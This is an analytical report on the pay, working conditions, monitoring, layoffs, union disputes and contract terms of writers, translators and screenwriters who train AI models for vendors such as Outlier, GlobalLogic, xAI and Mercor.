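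For *Kitap Çevirisinin Ardı*, Göktaş and Macit (2025) interviewed literary translators in Turkey, most of whom work freelance. The translators complained of low fees, late payment, broken contracts, work without royalties and no access to social security. Many treated translation as a second job. The researchers cite studies published between 2013 and 2021 that found similar problems in Poland, Croatia, Ireland and Iran, so generative AI did not create these conditions. Kanıdinç Kılınçarslan and Bogenç Demirel interviewed 28 people in Turkish publishing, including editors and publishers, for *How precarious are the working conditions of literary translators?* They also point out that studies often find literary translators complaining about their working conditions.

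Short tasks on Outlier can compete with book translation on pay. In a hypothetical case, a translator who receives $1,500, without royalties, for a novel that takes 500 hours earns $3 an hour. At $20 an hour on Outlier, she would earn $6.67 for a prompt that takes 20 minutes, as much as for two hours and 13 minutes of work on the novel.

The novel may still be worth more to her than its hourly pay. It carries her name and can lead to further commissions, while her work for Outlier is anonymous and confidential. The International Federation of Translators has held since 1963 that a translator should share in the income from a successful book. If a publisher pays no royalties, however, the advantages left are mainly reputation and the pleasure of the work. Göktaş and Macit found that idealism had drawn many translators to the profession.

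### The wage that a writer could earn elsewhere

Outlier's offer looks attractive or poor depending on what else a person can earn in the same hours. A rough test is how much unpaid time she can put in before the work pays no better than her alternative:

unpaid hours per paid hour = Outlier's rate / alternative rate − 1

The Turkish translator who would otherwise earn $3 an hour on a novel can work more than five and a half unpaid hours for every paid hour at $20 before the novel becomes the better choice. At $15, the limit is four unpaid hours. An American journalist who earns $25 an hour on Outlier and could earn $20 elsewhere reaches the limit at 15 unpaid minutes per paid hour. An onboarding session that is a minor nuisance to a translator in Istanbul can therefore give a journalist in California reason to quit.

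John's experience fits the test. His alternative paid close to the minimum wage and the rate was barely higher, so he had almost nothing to gain, and he gave up. He also had a PhD to begin. Clark's alternative had fallen, even though he lived in an expensive country, because his freelance journalism no longer supported his family. Differences in alternatives also explain why McCanna could find Outlier generous while an established reporter with steady commissions might find the same $35 unremarkable.

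Blass has seen her writing assignments fall significantly and attributes this to AI. If translators lose commissions in the same way, Outlier's offer becomes more attractive without any increase in pay, and a vendor could offer less. A translator who would have refused $15 an hour while publishers were offering work may accept it after those offers stop.

Recruitment has continued on these terms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) listed journalists and underemployed writers among the people training models for Outlier and its rivals, some of which paid specialists $150 an hour or more.

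Whether such work damages a writer's craft depends partly on what she does with the money. Farooq said that her creativity and ability to think declined while she was annotating data. The translators in Göktaş and Macit's study saw a strong link between translating as a second job and poorer translations, so having Outlier as a main job could make their books worse. But many of them already had another main job, and Osborne uses his salary from Meta to keep freelancing as a journalist. Outlier could support a translator's literary work in the same way if it offered regular hours, but its tasks can appear at one in the morning, which would make it hard for her to set aside time for a novel.

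## Writers among Google's raters and xAI's tutors

Some writers train models in regular jobs, with an hourly wage and a full working week. Google buys much of this work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic's "raters" score and rewrite the answers of Google's chatbot, Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hires its own "AI tutors" to train its chatbot, Grok. Both jobs are steadier than freelancing for Outlier, but hundreds of workers at each company lost theirs in 2025.

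### Teachers, novelists and PhDs

Ricardo Levario had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers wrote to him on LinkedIn. In May 2023 he became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", people hired mainly for their advanced degrees. He graded and rewrote the AI's answers and drafted detailed instructions for training it. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and using staffing agencies to find more, according to Fraizer (2025) in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*.

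The agencies approached people whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned writing, editing or a doctorate in the humanities. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* describes about 90 outside firms recruiting for this work. Some recruits said the agencies had misled them about how closely they would work with Google. Once hired, recruits had to keep the work secret and leave Google off their résumés.

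One team worked on Gemini's poetry. Allison Harbin, a former schoolteacher with a doctorate in English, compared her own job to marking an essay a pupil had plagiarised from the internet. GlobalLogic showed one of her edited answers to Google executives, but she says she received neither credit nor a promotion.

An advanced degree raised a rater's pay without changing the work much. In a survey run by raters and published with the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalists earned an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85, or 25% more. But Fraizer found that both groups did the same kind of work. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the union and the campaign group TechEquity, a scientist with a doctorate said that recruiters had wanted specialists in particular areas of biology, but all except one of the tasks were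 the same for everybody.

### Direct hires and agency workers

A rater's benefits depended on who had hired her and on what terms, as the raters' letter sets out.

| How GlobalLogic engaged the rater | Public holidays | Other leave | Sick leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | paid | paid | paid |
| Temporary direct hire | unpaid | unpaid | paid |
| Through a staffing agency | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid unless local law requires it |

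The raters counted six days of lost pay over the six weeks that included Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. For someone working eight hours a day at $21.85 an hour, that is $1,049. About 35% of survey respondents reported having holiday pay and only 15% sick leave, although under the official rules everyone entitled to holiday pay should also have had sick leave.

Fraizer reports that agency workers earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut. The survey suggests that the gap was usually smaller. Generalists without a promotion earned $16 to $19.57, so even the lowest paid made 82% of what the highest paid did. Super raters without a promotion earned $20 to $30, and only the lowest and highest paid among them differed by as much as Fraizer describes. Some super raters had started on $28 to $32 in 2023, so the two-thirds figure may partly reflect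 a difference between early and later recruits.

The raters also complained in the letter that the agencies paid nearly identical wages, which they took as a possible sign of collusion. A simpler explanation is that GlobalLogic paid every agency about the same for a rater's time.

Hiring through agencies also made it unclear who was responsible for late wages. Hayes Hightower Cooper told the Monitor that he went 28 days without pay while his agency and GlobalLogic each refused responsibility. His boss sent him the money through Venmo, a payment app. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, waited an extra month for one payment and said she never received her wages for her last few weeks.

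### Five minutes to check an answer

In 2023, Google's raters worked to deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*. Two years later, an agency worker at GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". She said she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task, while managers closely monitored her times.

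Some teams worked much faster. Mihai said her team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If they shared the work equally and kept to eight-hour days, each query took 38 seconds, which is long enough to notice a clumsy sentence but not to look up whether it is true.

At first, raters could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic to stop allowing this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters then had to assess the parts they understood. A novelist can judge whether a medical answer is clear, but if she misses a wrong dose, her favourable score may teach the model that the answer was good. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas said managers expected 97% accuracy after almost no training.

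The work could also be distressing. Rachael Sawyer, an agency worker, trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including child sexual abuse. GlobalLogic sent her a form acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She didn't sign it, and the company didn't pursue it, but other raters told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they felt forced to sign. One said raters needed a team leader's permission to leave an upsetting task. Outlier, by contrast, let Partika flag such material instead of rating it.

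### The survey and the firings

GlobalLogic's raters first organised in a WhatsApp group that about 120 people joined. They started a petition for better wages, and in March 2024 GlobalLogic or its agencies moved more of them to employee contracts with health benefits. The Monitor does not establish whether the pressure caused the change.

There was some reason to be cautious. In *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), the Alphabet Workers Union had announced legal charges on behalf of six Google raters who lost their jobs after publicly criticising their working conditions.

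On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but said that money and days off were not "really work-appropriate to share with everyone". Levario complained to Hitachi the next day. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied to him at 8:59 a.m. the following Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m.

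The manager's remarks matter because American law sometimes lets an employer ban all social conversation during work, but an employer that allows talk about pets must also allow talk about pay. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes the union's charge that GlobalLogic allowed other social conversation but not talk about pay, and fired Levario for starting conversations about wages. The recording supports the first allegation, and the speed of the dismissal supports the second.

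Union membership tripled after Levario left, but GlobalLogic then fired two more organisers. One, Michael Bailey, had recorded a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to "rally the troops" and shared the recording in a private union chat that a team leader had secretly joined. The other had warned colleagues that they could lose the right to join the union if they took on management duties.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces these rights, can order an employer to reinstate a worker with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump fired one of its members, and had regained it by April 2026. The union's first charge, in the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), was still open in December 2025. The NLRB also listed as open a charge the union had filed in May 2025 over a dismissal.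 In December 2025 an individual alleged similar retaliation in the NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025), though that person may not have been a rater.

Google responded that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", Google's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Google added that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and did not answer the Monitor's request for an interview.

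### The dismissals of 2025

In April 2025 the raters sent their pay letter to the heads of GlobalLogic and Google Cloud. They asked for common pay bands, paid leave for everyone, back pay for holidays since Thanksgiving, and clear information about how long their contracts would last. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people that year, and by May it had about 1,400 raters left.

HR Grapevine (2025), citing an investigation by Wired, reports that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August, most of them at GlobalLogic. Andrew Lauzon, who had worked there since March 2024, learned of his dismissal by email. When he asked why, he was told only that the project was in "ramp-down".

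Workers alleged that the company wanted to silence protest. The evidence is weaker than in Levario's case, because a fall in demand could explain layoffs on this scale, and xAI cut its own generalists a month later. According to Goreja, who also summarised the Wired report, some of those affected feared instead that they had trained the systems that replaced them.

### Writers at Accenture who won a contract

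Another group of writers on a Google project, employed by the consulting firm Accenture to write for Google Help, Google's support pages, began a union drive in June 2023. Accenture announced layoffs that summer. Tahlia Kirk, a writer and trainer on the team, said the layoffs would cut its American staff from about 130 people to 40, according to Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023). Those who stayed voted to unionise.

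In December 2024 the remaining 25 or so workers ratified an agreement with Accenture, described in Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). They won a permanent right to work from home, a ban on recording their keystrokes and mouse movements, and six weeks' paid time to look for another job if Accenture made cuts. Managers also have to consider the workers' views on new software, including AI tools.

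The union wants to negotiate with Google as well. In April 2026, the NLRB ruled in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026) that Google was a joint employer, meaning it had enough control over the writers' conditions to share the duty to bargain. Google said it did not object to a union but was not the writers' employer, according to Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling* (2026). A federal appeals court took up the dispute that month, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) reports.

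The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, and a victory for the Accenture writers might not help them much, because Google could end its contract with GlobalLogic. In an earlier case, Google let its contract with Cognizant, which supplied staff for YouTube Music, run out. A court then cancelled the order requiring Google to bargain with those workers because the two companies no longer shared a workforce (Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025)).

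The law may discourage Google from protecting its suppliers' staff. Google told the board that in July 2024 it had stopped setting minimum standards for Accenture's wages and benefits, and argued that this removed an important reason for calling Google an employer. The board refused to reopen the question. If a court later accepts the argument, clients that require their suppliers to pay decently will run a greater risk of being ruled employers than clients that don't.

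### xAI's tutors

xAI puts tutors on its own payroll, whereas its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms. The tutors label data and add context so that Grok can learn from it. In September 2025 there were about 1,500 people in the team, the largest in the company.

On the evening of Friday 12 September, xAI emailed at least 500 of its AI tutors without warning to say that it no longer needed most of its generalists. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025) quotes the message, in which the company called the cuts part of a plan to expand its specialist team. xAI would pay the tutors until their contracts ended on 30 November, about 11 weeks later, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

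xAI kept hiring people with expertise in subjects such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. This was bad news for writers whom xAI classed as generalists, but some creative skills counted as specialisms. In early 2026 xAI recruited comedians to make Grok funnier, as well as accountants and scientists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Hiring a comedian may be easier to justify than hiring a good general prose writer because the developer can name the fault the comedian is meant to fix.

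Specialists did not have lasting job security either. xAI made further layoffs in March 2026, some of them outside the training team, and by June it had paused hiring specialists, including those in creative fields. According to Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026), the human resources department could not keep up with applicants, and the pause was supposed to be temporary. Days later xAI put an engineer from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, in charge of the training team, which still included hundreds of experts (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)).

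### A regular job or Outlier

A generalist at GlobalLogic who worked 40 hours at the average wage earned $699 a week, compared with $125 to $250 for a typical week on Outlier. Hourly pay was closer. By the test in the previous section, 26 unpaid minutes for every paid hour would reduce Outlier's advertised average of $25 to the generalist's wage, and fewer than nine would reduce it to the super rater's. But McCanna's $35 was more than any super rater in the union's survey earned without a promotion.

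GlobalLogic's workers had regular work but got little more notice of layoffs than workers on Outlier, who could find their queue empty. Sawyer said people at GlobalLogic learned they had been laid off when their logins failed on a Monday morning. xAI and Accenture treated workers far better, with xAI giving 11 weeks of pay and Accenture giving six weeks of paid time to look for another job.

Raters who earned a wage were monitored too. Outlier's timers can reduce what a contractor earns for a task, while GlobalLogic's raters could be dismissed over their times. One agency worker recalled the man who ran Google's rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs. Of these employers, only Accenture accepted a contractual limit on monitoring, and it did so because its writers had a union.

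Employees have a legal right to organise that self-employed contractors on Outlier lack, but short contracts make that right harder to use. The Accenture writers took about 18 months from the start of their campaign to reach a signed agreement. GlobalLogic kept Levario on temporary terms for a full year, and Khan, the journalist who trained Grok, left xAI after six months.

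## Screenwriters working for Mercor and its rivals

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared that AI would take their work. By 2026, some film and television workers were training AI models. RightsTech's *Hollywood Workers Are Training AI Models as Job Prospects Grow Slim* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Hollywood Reporter article about current and former entertainment workers who take side jobs in AI training as their usual work becomes scarcer. They work from contract to contract, whereas xAI paid its tutors a salary.

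In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay that Wired ran with the Economic Hardship Reporting Project in May 2026, the screenwriter Fowler says she did 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, or about one every 12 days. She calls the contracts "soul-crushing" and compares the work to waiting tables, which many people in Hollywood have traditionally done between jobs.

### Interviews and unpaid tests

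An application to Mercor consists of a résumé, one or more assessments and anything else the listing asks for. An assessment may be a quiz, a written exercise or an AI interview, which Mercor defines as an automated on-camera interview with AI-generated questions. Applicants must take the interview on a computer, not a phone. They can retake an interview up to three times, but Mercor then resets their application progress.

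Mercor forbids applicants to use AI, copy from other sources or get help from one another on its tests unless a test explicitly allows it. It promises never to sell applicants' answers and to use them only to evaluate and match people. The promise matters to writers because a test for a writing job can look much like the job itself.

Because software conducts the interviews, each additional applicant costs Mercor very little, though the applicant still loses an evening. The researchers at New York University who hired summarisers on Upwork paid each applicant for a practice task, which gave them a reason to test only people they might hire. Mercor has much less reason to limit the number it tests. If a test takes three hours and one applicant in four gets a contract, applicants spend an average of 12 unpaid hours on tests for each contract awarded, and nine of those hours come from people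 who earn nothing.

Mercor reuses many assessments across listings, so a writer who passes one may not have to retake it for the next project. This helps people who stay with one vendor, but not someone who moves between five, as Fowler did, unless the vendors accept each other's results.

### Fowler's first contracts

Fowler's first contract paid $52 an hour. She got about 20 paid hours from it and earned $1,040, but she had also spent 20 unpaid hours on tests:

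($52 × 20) / (20 + 20) = $26 an hour

The project's short length lowered her effective pay as much as the tests did. The contract would have had to last about 129 paid hours, more than six times as long as it did, to raise her effective pay to $45 an hour.

Another of her projects offered $70 an hour, a third more than her first contract. By 1 December she had earned $180 from it, just over two and a half hours' pay and about a sixth of what she had earned from the first contract. A screenwriter choosing between two offers would want to know how many hours each will provide, but she can't learn that from the hourly rates.

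If all 20 of Fowler's contracts had required as much testing as the first, she would have spent 400 unpaid hours on tests, or ten full working weeks. The real total was probably lower, since some platforms must have given her more than one contract and may have reused her results. Any tests she took for unsuccessful applications would add to it.

### Paid by the monitored hour

Most Mercor contracts are hourly. Contractors install a time-tracking program called Insightful, start its timer when they begin work and stop it when they finish. Mercor requires them to record meetings and compulsory training as well as tasks, and calculates their pay from the logged hours. Under these terms, it pays for the kind of training that John, the Outlier contractor in Brighton, did unpaid, so most of the unpaid time at Mercor should come before a contract starts.

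While the timer runs, Insightful takes a few screenshots an hour and collects what Mercor calls activity signals. Mercor argues that this protects honest contractors by showing that their hours are real and their work is their own. Vendors have a reason to check, because detection software can miss machine-written text.

Monitoring of this kind suits raters better than writers. A rater clicks and types steadily, while a screenwriter may think for 15 minutes before writing a line. Whether those minutes count against her depends on how Mercor treats inactivity. Screenshots also create a risk for people in film, who often work under confidentiality agreements. If a writer has a studio's unreleased script open while the timer is running, a screenshot of it may go to a data vendor.

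Mercor pays weekly. The pay week closes at 11:59 p.m. on Friday in India, which is late morning in Los Angeles, so work done in California on Friday afternoon counts towards the next week. Mercor reviews the logs, resolves any flagged entries, and processes payment by the end of the following Wednesday. Stripe, the payment company, holds a contractor's first payout for another seven days. A writer who starts on a Monday may wait about 16 days for her first payment.

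Reviewers score the tasks, and Mercor can remove people from a project for poor performance or for breaking its policies. Scoring is less reliable for scripts and stories than for facts, since even the professional writers who edited machine prose for Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu disagreed widely about its quality. A contractor could therefore lose a project because her reviewer was strict.

### How a project ends

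Dzieza's feature about laid-off professionals follows a woman he calls Katya, who enjoyed her Mercor project and found the pay very good. "It was like having a real job," she told him. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. Katya had been planning to save the first and last months' rent for an apartment. Several days after that, Mercor emailed her another offer, to evaluate what seemed to be real people's conversations with chatbots.

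Katya's story is consistent with the procedure in Mercor's *Project Offboarding*. When a project ends, the contract formally ends too, and contractors soon lose access to tools such as Slack, where they message managers and each other. Katya's project was shorter than the time a new contractor may have to wait for a first payout. Asking for a permanent job would not have protected her, because Mercor hires people for its projects only as independent contractors and does not convert their contracts into employment. Some of them have challenged their classification as contractors in court.

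A developer may understandably stop a project without warning when it finds that a batch of data did not improve the model, or that another vendor's batch improved it more. Stopping that day rather than at the end of the month saves money. Under an employment contract, the employer bears some of the cost of such a decision, as xAI did when it paid its dismissed tutors for 11 weeks. At Mercor the contractors bear the cost, although they have no say in the decision and no information that would help them predict it.

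### Musen and Nova

Mercor's largest known closure of this kind was Musen, a project that employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Wilkins's *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. The contractors watched short videos from Meta's social media apps and helped train AI to identify the people and products in them. Mercor did not officially name the client, but workers were told it was Meta, according to a Dailymotion video that draws on interviews by Forbes. They earned $21 an hour. This was generalist work, not scriptwriting, but it was open to people whose better-paid projects had run out of work.

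Managers kept telling contractors that the client was happy and had extended the project to the end of the year. In Musen's last few weeks, however, Mercor sometimes paused the project and cut the hours it had promised. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor told contractors on 11 November 2025 that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor shut down the Slack group, and former contractors gathered on Reddit to work out what had happened.

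That day Mercor also offered some of them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who accepted told Business Insider the work was functionally the same. In its offer, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and "higher hour caps".

The steadier work had some value, since Musen's pauses had cost people money. But Nova's hourly rate was 24% lower, so someone who had earned $420 for 20 hours a week on Musen would have to work just over 26 hours to earn the same on Nova. The higher cap on hours helped only people who had been reaching the old one and wanted to work longer, and even they earned less per hour. Nova's rate was also 50 cents below California's minimum wage that year, which covers employees but not contractors.

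Because each project has its own contract, Mercor could lower pay by ending one project and offering another at a lower rate, without changing the rate on an existing contract. Each contractor had to choose alone between the $16 rate and no pay. One said that many had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to: "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing." The income was not guaranteed, however, since Mercor could end Nova as it had ended Musen.

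It isn't clear who kept the $5. Contractors across Mercor received two-thirds of what clients paid in the first half of 2026. If Musen's contractors received the same share, Meta was paying about $31.50 an hour. If Meta kept paying that rate for Nova, the contractors' share fell to about half. If Meta instead asked for a lower price, Mercor may have passed the whole reduction on to the contractors and gained nothing.

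### An average of $105 an hour

Fowler noticed that offers fell over the months she did this work. Mercor replied that its contractors earned an average of $105 an hour and that 30,000 people worked for it each week. Fowler's first contract paid half that average, and Musen paid a fifth.

Both claims can be true, because Mercor's average rate could be high, and even rise, while a screenwriter saw only worse offers. Suppose generalists earn $50 an hour and work 60% of the paid hours, while doctors, lawyers and other experts earn $180 and work the rest. The average is $102. If a year later generalists earn $45 and experts $170, but experts work 60% of the hours, the average rises to $120 even though every contractor's rate has fallen.

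An hourly average also doesn't show how many hours people work. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 implies that contractors earned an average of about $525 a week, which is five hours' work at $105 an hour. If a few people had full-time projects, everyone else averaged even less. Five hours a week is at the bottom of the range that Outlier describes as typical for its contractors.

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. Two-thirds of that half-year's revenue, divided among five million people, comes to about $82 each. Most of the network must therefore have earned little or nothing from Mercor in those six months. The weekly figure of 30,000 people also suggests this, since it is less than one in 160 of the total. The network may have been smaller when Mercor gave that figure, but only a very much smaller network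 would change the conclusion.

### Other accounts from the film industry

In August 2026 the Guardian reported in *The Hollywood creatives training AI to do their jobs* that such work paid between $12 and $200 an hour. Fowler's rates of $52 and $70 are towards the lower end of that range but do not look unusual. A contractor at the bottom of the range who also spent as much time on tests as on paid work would average $6 an hour.

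*As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes writers, editors and executives who take these jobs to make ends meet and find the pay unstable and the work chaotic. That executives are among them suggests the shortage of work reaches well beyond writers. Executives who used to commission scripts may also be competing with screenwriters for the same contracts.

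Some contractors get steady work. Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor, had been captioning and rating video clips for Mercor for six months when she talked to the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. Her work had lasted months longer than Katya's project.

| Worker or project | Hourly pay | Duration or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler, first contract | $52 | about 20 paid hours |
| Fowler, another project | $70 | about 2.6 paid hours by 1 December |
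| Katya, writing-related project | "very good" | paused after two days, then cancelled |
| Musen contractors | $21 | closed in November 2025, after pauses |
| Nova contractors | $16 | offered the day Musen closed |
| Williams, video clips | not reported | six months and continuing |

These accounts all describe unpredictable work, but they cannot establish how often projects collapse. A journalist is more likely to write about a contractor who has lost three projects than one who has billed 15 hours a week since spring. Contractors also have reasons to keep quiet, and those with a good project have more to lose by talking than those whose project has ended. Everyone from Musen who talked to Forbes asked to remain anonymous, and Fowler says her Hollywood colleagues train AI in secret.

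Advertised rates for specialists were much higher in late 2026. In November, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor were recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work, show how they approach problems and evaluate a model's responses. The vendors and job boards that publish such figures have an interest in attracting applicants. A large pool of workers lets a vendor promise developers that it can staff any project quickly, even if most of those workers are idle.

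A screenwriter's pay depends heavily on whether the vendor treats her as a specialist. Vendors can easily check a lawyer's degree and licence, but most writers lack such credentials. Screen credits are a reasonable substitute, though a credit on a cancelled series may impress a recruiter less than it would a producer. Fowler's rates fall between Musen's and those in Malone's report, which may mean vendors have not settled on what a screenwriter is worth to them.

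### The fall in film work

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University. Production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that creative and media employment across the United States shrank by 200,000 jobs after the release of ChatGPT.

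A count of jobs before and after a date can't establish that AI caused the losses, although the article's headline blames it. In the same period, strikes stopped much of Hollywood for months in 2023, and streaming companies cut back after years of heavy spending on new series. A comparison that starts in October 2022 therefore uses an unusually good time as its baseline. AI may have contributed, particularly in more recent years, but the figures don't show how much.

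Whatever the cause, the losses have strengthened the vendors' bargaining position. A screenwriter who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere should accept no more than 18 unpaid minutes for each paid hour at $52. If she could earn only $20 elsewhere, she could accept up to an hour and 36 minutes. Fowler's first contract, with one unpaid hour for each paid one, would have been a bad deal in the first case but tolerable in the second. As film work disappears, more writers are left with only lower-paid alternatives, and vendors can lengthen their tests without running out of applicants.

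### Whether trainers are building their replacements

Williams told the Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about training AI to take her job someday. The argument behind the joke is that she would lose the gig first and her profession later. A developer buys examples of a skill because its model lacks that skill, and no longer needs the contractor once the model has learned it. The developer can then sell the same skill to everyone who used to employ her.

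In a passage that Longreads selected from his feature, Dzieza writes that the number of people doing data work may keep growing, but any particular gig lasts only until machines can mimic it. Expertise takes years to acquire, he argues, so people will eventually "run out of skills to sell". Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*, which summarises a Bloomberg feature from April 2026, describes Mercor asking doctors, lawyers and consultants to break their jobs down into step-by-step tasks for models to learn from. A screenwriter who explains why a scene needs to end two lines earlier is also breaking down her work for a model to learn from.

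How far the argument applies depends on the task. Captioning clips is different work from editing them. It helps a video generator connect words with images, which threatens the people who shoot footage at least as much as those who cut it. Musen's contractors taught AI to recognise products in short videos, a skill that is obviously useful in advertising but not in screenwriting. Writing example scenes, or criteria for judging dialogue, is much closer to a screenwriter's job. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers often prefer a fine-tuned model's prose, which gives writers doing those tasks good reason to worry.

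#### One refusal changes little

Contractors often say that if they turn down a project, somebody else will take it. Mercor has five million people in its network and could replace almost any individual, but this argument applies only to one person's choice.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 screenwriters each earn $5,000 by training models, and the models cost the profession $10 million in lost work, spread evenly. Each trainer causes $10,000 of the loss but bears only $1 of it, so she is $4,999 better off accepting the work than declining it. Once every screenwriter has lost $1,000, each trainer is $4,000 ahead and each of the other 9,000 is $1,000 behind. The profession as a whole earns $5 million and loses $10 million.

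The conflict in this example is mostly between writers who train models and writers who don't. A trainer is right that refusing the work would hardly help her, but her colleagues are also right that she is being paid while others bear the loss. The trainers' work would cause little of the damage if developers could get nearly the same models from scraped scripts.

A collective refusal could change the outcome, but the Musen contractors couldn't afford one, even though thousands of them worked on one project and shared a Slack group, which gave them a better chance to organise than most screenwriters have. When the group closed, they also lost the easiest place to do so. Film unions have focused on the studios. IATSE, which represents film crews, accepts AI as a tool provided its members don't lose jobs. A crew member who labels footage for a data vendor can't know whether the model she trains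 will meet that condition.

#### Models still need human judgement

Foody makes the case for Mercor by arguing that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He writes that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested a model. He adds that professional work requires knowing how to do a task and how a particular company wants it done, and that no model inherently knows either. Malone quotes Mary L. Gray, who co-wrote *Ghost Work*, a book on the hidden labour behind AI, as arguing that technology researchers have no training in the social dynamics "that make us tick". Malone takes the hiring of experts as a sign that AI may not replace them.

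Foody has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with Dzieza's. Demand for human expertise could grow for decades while each expert's knowledge sells for only a year or two. A vendor can move from screenwriters to accountants and then to structural engineers, but a screenwriter can't change fields that way. She may do better selling the second kind of knowledge, since a studio's tastes change with its executives and a model trained on last year's notes will be out of date. But the people who have that knowledge mostly work at studios now, and a writer who has been out of work since 2023 has less of it every year.

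Gray's point supports paying people who understand how others behave, including most good dramatists, but it is a weaker reason to expect that models won't learn from them. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor as a challenge to this belief because it hires people from many professions to teach models the human judgement that some executives have presented as workers' protection against AI. Mercor's spending also gives some reason to doubt that belief, since Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. But those salaries exclude payments to contractors, which are probably far larger, so Mercor still depends heavily on people for now.

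#### The money is needed now

The most common reply is that workers need to pay the rent. This explains why people accept, and it is hard to fault someone for choosing a certain fee over an uncertain loss that would come later and fall mostly on others. Many had also lost their jobs before they took the work. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who now works for Mercor, was laid off in 2024, so refusing to train a model would not have protected his job.

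The reply depends on the pay, though, and the pay soon stopped on Fowler's first contract and Katya's project. A contractor who accepts the risk to her profession in return for an income needs that income to last long enough to pay for something, such as a year's rent or the time to write her own script.

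## What the contracts say and what the lawsuits claim

A screenwriter who accepts a project from Mercor first signs an offer letter. Before logging any hours, she must also sign a worker agreement, a tax form, and an agreement on confidentiality and inventions. Mercor lets contractors read each document before signing, but it uses the same text for everyone and will not remove or change a section.

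Two other vendors publish terms that show what such contracts contain. The terms of Toloka (2026), a Dutch vendor whose platforms include Mindrift, took effect in January. The American company HumanSignal runs an annotation platform where contractors do tasks for its customers.

### Who owns the work

Under Toloka's terms, the customer owns work as soon as a contractor creates it, unless the task instructions make Toloka the owner. In that case, Toloka first treats the work as "made for hire", a category in American copyright law that makes the hirer the legal author. If the work does not qualify, the contractor assigns all her rights to Toloka instead. American authors can usually cancel an assignment after 35 years, but this right does not cover work made for hire.

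The owner may cut, adapt or publish the text, or combine it with other works, without naming the writer. She waives her moral rights, which in many countries let authors insist on a credit and object to damaging changes. Where the law forbids such a waiver, she promises not to use those rights in ways that interfere with the customer. Her payment for the task covers all future uses.

On Toloka, ownership passes when the contractor creates the work, not when she gets paid, and the terms do not return rights in rejected work. If a customer refuses a whole story, the writer may end up with neither the fee nor the right to sell it elsewhere, whereas an author whose story is rejected by a magazine can still sell it. Unless Toloka finds fraud or forbidden automation, it may reject a task only if the result both falls short of the instructions and is unusable, and it owes part of the fee if part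 of the work is usable. The writer has seven days to object, and if Toloka lets her revise the story, it pays nothing extra for her time.

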